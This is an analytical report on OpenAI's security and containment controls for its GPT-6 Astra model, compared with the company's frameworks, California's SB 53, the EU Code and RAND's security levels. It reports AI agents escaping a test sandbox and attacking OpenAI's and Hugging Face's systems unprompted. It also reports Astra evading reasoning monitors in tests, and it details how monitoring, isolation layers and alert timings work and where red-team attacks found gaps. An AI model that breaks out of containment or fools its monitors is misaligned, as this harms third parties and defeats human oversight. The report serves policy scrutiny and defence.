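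OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. It announced the revision eleven days after its warning about Astra, and Axios reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had only imagined before. OpenAI then released Astra under the old text, which is still in force. This did not strictly break a promise, because OpenAI had only said it "expected" to make the revision, but the update could have supplied the standard that the halt rule depends on.

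Calvin, Johnson and Wildeford made their criticisms before the Astra warning and were talking about other models. But Calvin's question about a Critical standard applies equally to Astra, and OpenAI has only partly answered it. The company says its safeguards are sufficient but has not explained what standard they meet.

Johnson had already clashed with OpenAI over another clause. In February 2026 the Midas Project warned that the company might have skipped required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that the clause covers only models that can also act alone over long periods. After the Hugging Face attack, in which the models reportedly operated independently for days, Johnson asked where the safeguards were now. In both cases OpenAI wrote the disputed wording and decides what it means, so critics have little chance of settling such an argument.

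On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of the halt rule better than its wording. It slowed down, improved its protections and let work resume as it put them in place. This looks more like the 2023 rule, which let a dangerous model stay in development if protections reduced its risk enough, and let safety work continue throughout. But the 2023 rule would also have required OpenAI to score Astra with its protections in place and get a result of High or lower. OpenAI dropped such scores in 2025 and has not published one for Astra.

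Competition will make the rule harder to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, withdrew its own commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last and how strong they would be, and both companies were preparing to go public.

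OpenAI has kept its rule that it must halt development of Critical models until it has specified a standard. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Critical too, so it is still developing Critical models despite the rule.

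## The security controls OpenAI introduced for Astra

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI described many new controls on the systems where it trains and tests models. It has not published a Critical standard, and together these controls are the closest thing to one in practice.

In July, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped the environment meant to contain them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot".

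### Protecting other systems from the model

Most of the new controls protect other systems from the model, because the danger in July came from the model itself, whereas the practices in Appendix C.3 mainly keep intruders out.

Research systems need this more than products do. To measure how well a model can hack, OpenAI has to turn off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that research work often lacks the safeguards the company uses for customers, so the environment has to contain the model without them.

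Some of the new controls, such as limits on sending data out of a group of servers, also make theft harder. Others do little to prevent it. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will not detect an engineer copying files.

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload (a job such as a training run or a test) before letting it resume. OpenAI introduced the stricter rules for Astra in August.

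Some of the controls apply to all research, some to models at least as capable as Sol, and some only to Astra. The strictest level applies to Astra, to OpenAI's cyber models and to all other cyber-related work, whichever model is used. Covering all cyber-related work matters because a rule for Astra alone would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the July incident, which was about the same scale as Sol.

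### Encrypting weights and checkpoints

On 7 August, OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its controls for "higher-capability models". In September, it reported more specifically that it encrypted checkpoints of Astra and similar models. A training run can leave many checkpoints, any of which a thief could run, and an old one in storage may get less attention than the finished model.

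OpenAI did not explain in either post who holds the keys or whether the weights stay encrypted while the model is running. It had already listed weight encryption in the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, so the main addition in August seems to be the mention of checkpoints.

OpenAI also wrote in late August that it was "further controlling access to model weights", without giving details. It had quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July incident.

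### Isolating workloads and networks

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code or other untrusted code. The requirement also covers software that a model's output could compromise, such as a grading program that opens files the model produced. Whether the requirement applies depends on the type of work, not the model's rating.

The technical report adds that high-risk or untrusted code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A model that takes over the virtual machine still has to break out of it before it can access the real machine.

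OpenAI designed its new network controls so that a single break-in does not give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A workload with no direct connection to these networks can still reach them if a shared service provides an indirect route. OpenAI therefore put one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. A model that escaped its sandbox would still face the cluster's firewall, and further controls are meant to stop it from changing the firewall's rules. Even if an entire cluster were compromised, OpenAI wrote, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

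These network controls cover all research clusters, with tighter rules for high-risk work. In August, high-risk workloads could reach the internet only through a service that stores copies of web content. Other research could use the same service to fetch live pages, if OpenAI approved it case by case.

OpenAI also checks approved connections for signs of exfiltration and unusual volumes of data, a control with no equivalent in Appendix C.3. This is probably the most useful addition against theft of the weights, because the weight files are so large.

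OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A standing privilege is one that an account can use at any time, even when its owner does not need it. OpenAI did not limit this change to particular models.

### Training offline

By October, OpenAI had gone further and stopped allowing frontier models in general, not only Astra, to access the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI called this "building an offline world".

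An offline environment is also easier to monitor because any connection is a violation, so software can respond without waiting for a person. If a model may use some websites, staff have to work out which of its connections are suspicious. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

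### Testing the defences

In August, OpenAI was still developing tools that would use its own models to test its research environments regularly. By 23 October, it had used its strongest models to attack its containment on a large scale. OpenAI grouped the findings into three categories: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating across isolated tasks. The August controls were meant to prevent the first two. Finding such weaknesses in a test is much better than finding them in another incident, but the results suggest that the controls were not yet as strong as described.

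Testing continued in November, when OpenAI announced a security "sprint" with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, whose researchers would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. The sprint covers OpenAI's systems as a whole.

Two weeks later, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began a different kind of check. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will work in a secure space on site and evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They may be able to confirm claims about monitoring that outsiders have been unable to verify. OpenAI did not list protecting the weights from theft among the subjects to be evaluated.

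### Monitoring and the 30-minute targets

OpenAI detected the July activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet. It already had monitors that read models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but was not running them on these tests.

In the new system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (each word or piece of a word it produces). They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

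OpenAI requires this monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher" during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools in other internal work. When OpenAI released Astra, it added similar monitoring of customers' use of the model with tools.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something of concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour could pass between a monitor flagging an action and staff stopping it. The 35-second limit announced in November shortens only the last step, because it starts when someone gives the instruction to stop.

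Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the attack. Astra took 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system in expert tests, so staff might well interrupt an attack that the model had to invent. They would be much less likely to interrupt one that the model or another agent had already worked out.

The second 30-minute rule may matter more than the first because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert was not a false alarm, so under the new rule staff would have had to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough. In August OpenAI was also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

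OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so tests that kept 1,000 chips busy would need the equivalent of about 200 more for monitoring. The proportion varies a great deal between workloads, but it is high enough that a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to monitor less.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to catch that kind of behaviour, so a different attack would be a fairer test.

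Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, and classifiers that inspect its internal activity should depend less on what it writes. Still, monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

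### Comparison with Appendix C.3

The table compares the new controls with the High standard. The last column shows how OpenAI stated each control, which affects how easily the company could drop or change it.

| New control | Nearest practice in Appendix C.3 | What changed | Number attached | How OpenAI stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of weights and checkpoints | "Data encryption" | Names the files | None | Description |
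| Workload isolation | Isolated workloads | Stricter: virtual machines for untrusted code | None | Requirement |
| Network isolation | Network segmentation | Stricter: two independent layers, and checks on data volumes | None | Requirement for high-risk work, otherwise description |
| Fewer standing privileges | Least privilege | Stricter | None | Description |
| Offline training | None | New | None | Description of current practice |
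| Automated attacks by OpenAI's models | Adversarial testing | Stricter: intended to be continuous | None | Description |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Monitoring of logs | New | Alert within 30 minutes, at a cost of about 20 percent | Requirement, but the time is a target |
| Pausing after a serious alert | Round-the-clock incident response | Stricter: staff pause unless they can rule out a problem | 30 minutes | Expectation of staff |
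| Halting a model's output | None | New | 35 seconds | Description |

Appendix C.3 does not include offline training, but Appendix C.2 already included limits on internet access among its examples. OpenAI has in effect moved some of those examples into its security programme and started to apply them during training.

The numbers all concern speed or cost. As in Appendix C.3, nothing shows how strong an attacker the controls should withstand.

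The posts also add little to the parts of Appendix C.3 on people and suppliers. OpenAI promised only "recommended" security controls for high-risk work by outside organisations that test its models.

### Which of these controls bind OpenAI

OpenAI used its firmest language on 18 August, when it wrote that it "now require[s]" stronger isolation and that monitoring "is required" for models at Sol's level and above. Running a covered test without monitoring would now break a published rule, but the alert time is only a target, which OpenAI would miss if an alert took two hours.

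OpenAI's wording was inconsistent even within August. Eight days after announcing that it required stronger sandboxes, OpenAI wrote that it was "implementing" them. The technical report lists its improvements under "Changes made", but several were unfinished, including tools to shut down tests across the company and a system to end a test if staff don't respond to an alert. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". This may be the shutdown tool it was building in August.

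These controls appear in OpenAI's posts and reports but not in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could relax them without revising the framework, and perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing. In September OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it described its own list of practices as "initial guidelines" and expected them to evolve.

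*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, calls on governments to require developers across the industry to secure the systems they control, and cites the July incident as a reason.

The 2025 framework somewhat limits how far OpenAI could weaken these controls on its own, because it still requires the company to sufficiently minimise a Critical model's risks during development. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was doing so if it abandoned isolation or monitoring altogether. It could much more easily defend a smaller change, such as doubling the alert time or letting some training runs back onto the internet.

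## The security chapter in OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

California can fine OpenAI for failing to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) of 28 May 2026, so the company has less freedom to depart from it than from its August posts. Two of the FGF's twenty pages deal with security.

### Two frameworks side by side

OpenAI wrote the FGF to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The California act, enacted in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", and the FGF is OpenAI's. Under the EU code, the FGF serves as a public summary of a fuller safety and security framework.

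The Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside the FGF and includes practices that go beyond the law. The legal definition of a serious risk is much broader than the Preparedness Framework's. The FGF covers a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FGF also covers "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the Code requires its signatories to consider. This is close to persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

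Violating the Preparedness Framework does not automatically violate the FGF. The FGF refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's Appendix B for governance details, but it does not mention Appendix C.3, which contains the High security standard. A prosecutor could still cite OpenAI's statement that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices".

### What California requires

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is security, which *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists as "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or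 outside the company.

The act sets no minimum for those practices. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, so OpenAI could have met the duty to publish by describing weak security. But it must follow any practice it publishes. If OpenAI writes that it encrypts stored weights and then leaves a copy unencrypted, it could owe up to $1 million, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

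Legislators weakened the bill before passing it by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million. OpenAI may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. If a foreign intelligence service copied Astra's weights and used them quietly, OpenAI would probably not have to tell the state.

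Employees may be a better source of information. The act protects staff who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the act and have reasonable cause to believe it. A security engineer who knew that OpenAI was ignoring a control in the FGF could therefore report it. Contractors have no such protection because legislators removed them from the bill.

### What the EU Code asks for

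The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI as a signatory to the voluntary Code, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Code's security rules are in its chapter for the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter in full.

Signatories to the Code commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable. The commitment applies from a model's development until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It therefore clearly applies before deployment, whereas Appendix C.3 leaves some doubt about whether its controls do.

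A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is much narrower than the marginal-risk clause in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI could invoke even if a rival kept its weights private.

The Code then requires a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers the company's security is meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The Code does not specifically require the goal to include state attackers, but a company with a model like Astra could hardly claim not to expect them.

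To meet the goal, signatories implement the security measures listed in the Code's Appendix 4. They can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase the measures in as their models become more capable.

### OpenAI's measures compared with the Code's

The FGF sorts OpenAI's measures under four headings, which closely follow the Code's own. One of them, interface access, means reaching the weights through software, such as a research tool that runs the model, rather than by opening the files. An attacker might use such a tool to extract information about the weights a little at a time, and limits on the tool's output slow this down.

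| Part of the Code's list | What OpenAI describes in the FGF | What the Code also lists |
|---|---|---|
| General security | No separate heading | Zero trust, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular patching |
| Unreleased weights | Encryption at rest and in transit, monitoring, access controls, physical security | A register of every place that stores weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption, protection of weights in use |
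| Interface access | Authorised staff only, regular reviews, rate limits, monitoring | Access reviews at least every six months, security reviews of the software, a limit on how many people have less restricted access |
| Insider threats | Staff screening and training, monitoring for unusual activity, sandboxes, restricted egress | Checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, vulnerability scans, outside audits, ways to report flaws, round-the-clock response | Integrity tests of staff, intrusion detection on all networks and devices |

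OpenAI calls its list "non-exhaustive", so it may well follow everything in the right-hand column. The fuller framework behind the public summary could also be more detailed. But the Code shows that a public document can give figures such as 256 bits or six months without helping a thief much.

The FGF also cites more certificates and standards than Appendix C.3 does. OpenAI aligns its programme with ISO 27001 and three related standards: 27017 on cloud services, 27018 on personal data in public clouds, and 27701 on managing privacy. The last two mainly help customers concerned about their data and have little to do with preventing weight theft. OpenAI relies on SOC 2 Type II audits too, which have the same limits here as under the High standard.

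### What is firmer than Appendix C.3

Several measures in the FGF are more concrete than anything in the High standard:

- Encryption: Appendix C.3 has only "data encryption". The FGF applies encryption to model weights, both in storage and when they move between machines. It does not cover weights in use.
- Multi-party approval: In Appendix C.3 this covers changes to critical infrastructure. In the FGF it is one of the controls on access to weights.
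- Restricted egress: OpenAI runs models in sandboxes that limit outgoing connections by default. Staff would have to open a route out deliberately, which is safer than relying on them to remember to close one.
- Personnel: OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, neither of which Appendix C.3 mentions.

However, the chapter words some commitments more firmly than others. OpenAI states that it encrypts weights, so an auditor who found an unencrypted copy in storage would have found a breach. Multi-party approval appears only in an "e.g." list, and OpenAI could argue that it never promised to use every example. OpenAI also says it "may" monitor and log how it grants interface access, so it could hardly breach that statement by not doing so. The chapter also promises incident response "27/7/365", apparently a typo for "24/7/365".

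The FGF does not specify a class of attacker. It refers to "network, device, and personnel risks", which are routes into OpenAI's systems that either an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service could use. This is the most important omission, because the Code makes the choice of attackers the starting point for everything else.

European regulators may know more about OpenAI's security than the public does. Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes its Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. The report should also compare the measures with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's work on protecting weights. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If OpenAI is following the Code, it has told the AI Office which attackers it is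 trying to stop.

### Three tiers of risk and one list of measures

OpenAI sorts capability into three tiers in each of three areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. In cybersecurity, Tier 2 resembles the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats its Critical threshold almost word for word. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, and a Tier 3 model can gather resources even when people are actively trying to stop it.

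The security chapter doesn't mention these tiers. It describes one set of measures for all of OpenAI's frontier models, so readers can't tell what changes when a model moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The risk of theft could differ greatly between the two tiers, because a criminal group might be content with a Tier 2 hacking model, while a government might spend years trying to get a Tier 3 one.

The Code requires a signatory's framework to describe, at a high level, the safety and security measures the company would need once a model reaches each tier. OpenAI's full framework may do so, but the public summary does not.

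METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, shows what the link could look like. Before its fictional company develops a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no more than the cost of human experts, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. METR warned that the template's measures might not be sufficient, but an outsider could check whether a company had followed them because they specify a capability, a level of protection and a deadline.

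Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity has created another problem with the tiers, because it puts the model in Tier 3, the highest in the May document. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that a company plans for the next level before reaching it. To comply, OpenAI would need to add a fourth cyber tier and describe the security that goes with it.

### Who can enforce what

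The power to enforce these commitments depends on where OpenAI made them:

- Preparedness Framework: No regulator enforces it directly. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover claims about security in a system card. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- FGF in California: Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The FGF makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance.
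- AI Act in the EU: The Commission's AI Office enforces the act itself rather than the voluntary Code. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the starting dates as 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the responsible company.

The AI Office may struggle to check security claims in much depth. When the safety chapter was published in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting praised the office's staff but noted their small number, and called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

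### California's lawsuit

California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

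The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little oversight in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

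The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with any profits from the alleged practices. He also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it works, which could matter more to the company than the fines.

Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "failed to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case centres on OpenAI's failure to contain and supervise its models, not on theft of the weights. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.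 The company pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Two statements in the FGF look less credible after July. OpenAI wrote in May that it ran models in sandboxes with restricted egress by default and that "environments are continuously monitored". About six weeks later, its agents reached the internet, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice.

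The statement about sandboxes is easier to defend, because the sandboxes existed and OpenAI did not promise that they would hold. OpenAI could answer that it had some monitoring tools, one of which had raised an alert in June. It could also argue that the FGF's risk procedures did not cover the test, because they apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

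## How the requirements compare with the RAND security levels

OpenAI has not published which attackers its High standard should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American non-profit research organisation RAND, provides a widely used scale for specifying this. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

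RAND cited OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework as an example of a policy that ties security to a model's risk, and observed that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. It offered its security levels as "a rough blueprint" for companies still developing such plans. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 without adopting the levels.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND grades individual operations, not organisations. A skilled hacking group that makes a half-hearted attempt on a company counts as a weaker attacker than the same group after months of preparation. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

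| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
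| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

SL3 covers insiders because they already have access, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less money than a crime syndicate. A company at SL2 could keep out most professional hackers and still have its weights stolen by one employee.

SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much a state wants a particular target. RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. It is also less confident about defence at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, than at the first four levels, where a system "can likely thwart" them.

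To decide which protections belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of at most 20 percent, and 5 meant more than 80 percent. RAND then generally placed a protection at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks.

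RAND scores bribery 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for crime syndicates, so serious measures against insiders begin at SL3. Training a spy and getting them hired scores 1 for syndicates, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. A company can therefore ignore that method unless it worries about states.

### What separates the levels

SL1 consists of basics such as multi-factor authentication and an access log. The higher levels differ in both strictness and cost, as these examples from RAND's much longer lists show.

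| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Servers only, never laptops | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Access | The whole relevant development team, using hardware keys | At most 20 people can make copies | No one or two people can enter the storage area without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
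| Staff | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Background checks for everyone, with screening every six months for those with access | Checks like those for people who handle US nuclear weapons | Physical protection for people with sensitive access |
| Security team | Someone qualified on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state hackers | A dedicated team searching for zero-days |
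| Independent layers | No number set | Two | Four | Eight |

The last row is stricter than ordinary defence in depth because each layer has to hold even if every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. The required number of layers rises with the security level because attackers at the higher levels are likely to have several zero-days, each of which might defeat a layer.

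RAND can ask for limits on output because it is protecting weights, which are large, and not secrets in general. In one SL3 option, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful, but copying a tenth would still take 28 years.

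A hard limit on outbound data works even when nobody notices the theft. The closest control OpenAI has published is a check for unusual volumes of data on approved connections, which helps only if someone reacts quickly. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

### Whether OpenAI names a level

Neither the 2025 framework nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) mentions a RAND level. The security passages in OpenAI's system cards, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra, do not give one either.

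OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't show which RAND level its security meets, either. In August 2026 OpenAI promised "stricter security controls" for its more capable models, and at Astra's release it reported "stricter isolation". "Stricter" only compares the controls with OpenAI's own earlier ones. A company could use the word whether it had gone from stopping amateurs to stopping opportunists or from stopping criminals to stopping most spies.

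Other developers are more specific than OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, uses the RAND levels to recommend security for particular capabilities.

### OpenAI's controls against RAND's measures

The table below compares some of RAND's measures with two sets of OpenAI documents. One column covers the sixteen practices that OpenAI lists in Appendix C.3. The other covers the measures in the OpenAI FGF and the controls and credentials that the company announced during 2026. "In part" means that OpenAI describes a similar but weaker, narrower or vaguer measure. "Omitted" means that these documents do not describe the measure, though OpenAI may take it privately.

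| RAND measure | Appendix C.3 | 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1:** multi-factor authentication | Covered | Covered |
| **SL1:** least privilege | Covered | Covered |
| **SL2:** qualified staff on call at all hours | Covered | Covered |
| **SL2:** penetration tests by outsiders | In part: requires outside audits, but does not say who runs the tests | Covered |
| **SL2:** 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with managed keys | In part: "data encryption" | In part: names weights and checkpoints, but no strength or key system |
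| **SL2:** updates within 7 days on staff devices and 21 on production systems | In part: no deadline | In part: scans for flaws, with no deadline |
| **SL2:** no weights on laptops, and controls on stray copies | Omitted | Omitted |
| **SL3:** background checks and repeated screening | Omitted | In part: screening, with no interval |
| **SL3:** two people approve changes to sensitive code | In part: critical infrastructure | In part: multi-party approval for access to weights |
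| **SL3:** staff use weights only through interfaces that resist copying | Omitted | In part: rate limits, with no figure |
| **SL3:** two independent layers, each tested alone | In part: several layers | In part: two independent sets of network controls |
| **SL3:** attacks by an elite outside team with code and staff credentials | In part: no set team or access | In part: outside researchers and OpenAI's own models |
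| **SL4:** hardware limits on all outgoing data | Omitted | Omitted |
| **SL4:** encryption of weights in use | Omitted | Omitted |
| **SL4:** constant automated attempts to get data out | Omitted | In part: large-scale attacks by OpenAI's models |
| **SL4:** controls matching FedRAMP High | In part: FedRAMP, with no level | In part: Moderate, for two products |
| **SL4:** a security team that can overrule other teams | Omitted | In part: staff should pause work after a serious alert |
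| **SL5:** a completely isolated network for weights | Omitted | In part: training without internet access |
| **SL5:** protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence | Omitted | Omitted |
| **SL5:** eight independent layers | Omitted | Omitted |

Among the measures selected here, the only ones Appendix C.3 fully covers are from SL1 and SL2. The 2026 documents partly cover several SL3 and SL4 measures that Appendix C.3 omits, but they don't fully cover any measure above SL2 either.

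The most surprising omission is a rule on laptops and stray copies, because such a rule takes little effort and comes early on RAND's scale. RAND treats gathering the weights into a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. Strong encryption of the main copy doesn't help if a researcher left another copy on an old test server. OpenAI's requirement to limit access to all models may lead it to control such copies in practice, but an auditor could not assume that from the text.

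Some of the partial matches exist because OpenAI was solving a different problem. RAND's SL4 includes software that is placed alongside the weights and constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that the company learns immediately if the isolation has a gap. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment because it was worried about a model escaping, but the same test could reveal a way for a thief to steal the weights.

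The comparison also leaves out some of OpenAI's work, because RAND limited its report to the theft, copying and imitation of weights. Its scale doesn't cover a monitor that reads a model's reasoning or the ability to stop a model within 35 seconds.

### Why the table cannot yield a level

A RAND security level means that attackers with certain resources would probably fail, whereas OpenAI has published a list of security activities. To judge which level OpenAI meets, an assessor would need to know how well it performs each activity, and the company keeps most of that information private. For example, RAND expects an SL3 company to have at least two dozen security staff, including someone with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, but neither Appendix C.3 nor the FGF gives the size or experience of OpenAI's team.

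Counting the matches would not show how secure a company is, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND warns that strong protection against malicious code does not make up for weak protection against bribery or a physical break-in. A company could meet nineteen of the twenty measures in the table and still have its weights stolen because it lacked the twentieth. It could also be secure without a listed measure if it achieved the same goal another way.

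The security level may also vary within OpenAI. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and copies that customers run on their own premises. OpenAI might protect its public service to SL3 and a research cluster to SL2, in which case a model stored in both places would be protected only to SL2.

Even with full access, two competent assessors might disagree about the upper levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed only modestly on SL3. Above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must have no more than a few tens of people with access, and whether limits on output work.

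Nobody issues certificates for the RAND security levels. RAND wrote that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. In another report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, and identified four foundations: capable institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The five levels offer a starting point for the security requirements but don't provide the other three foundations.

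Outsiders could not currently verify a claim by OpenAI that it had reached SL3, though they would know what to test.

### Outside estimates

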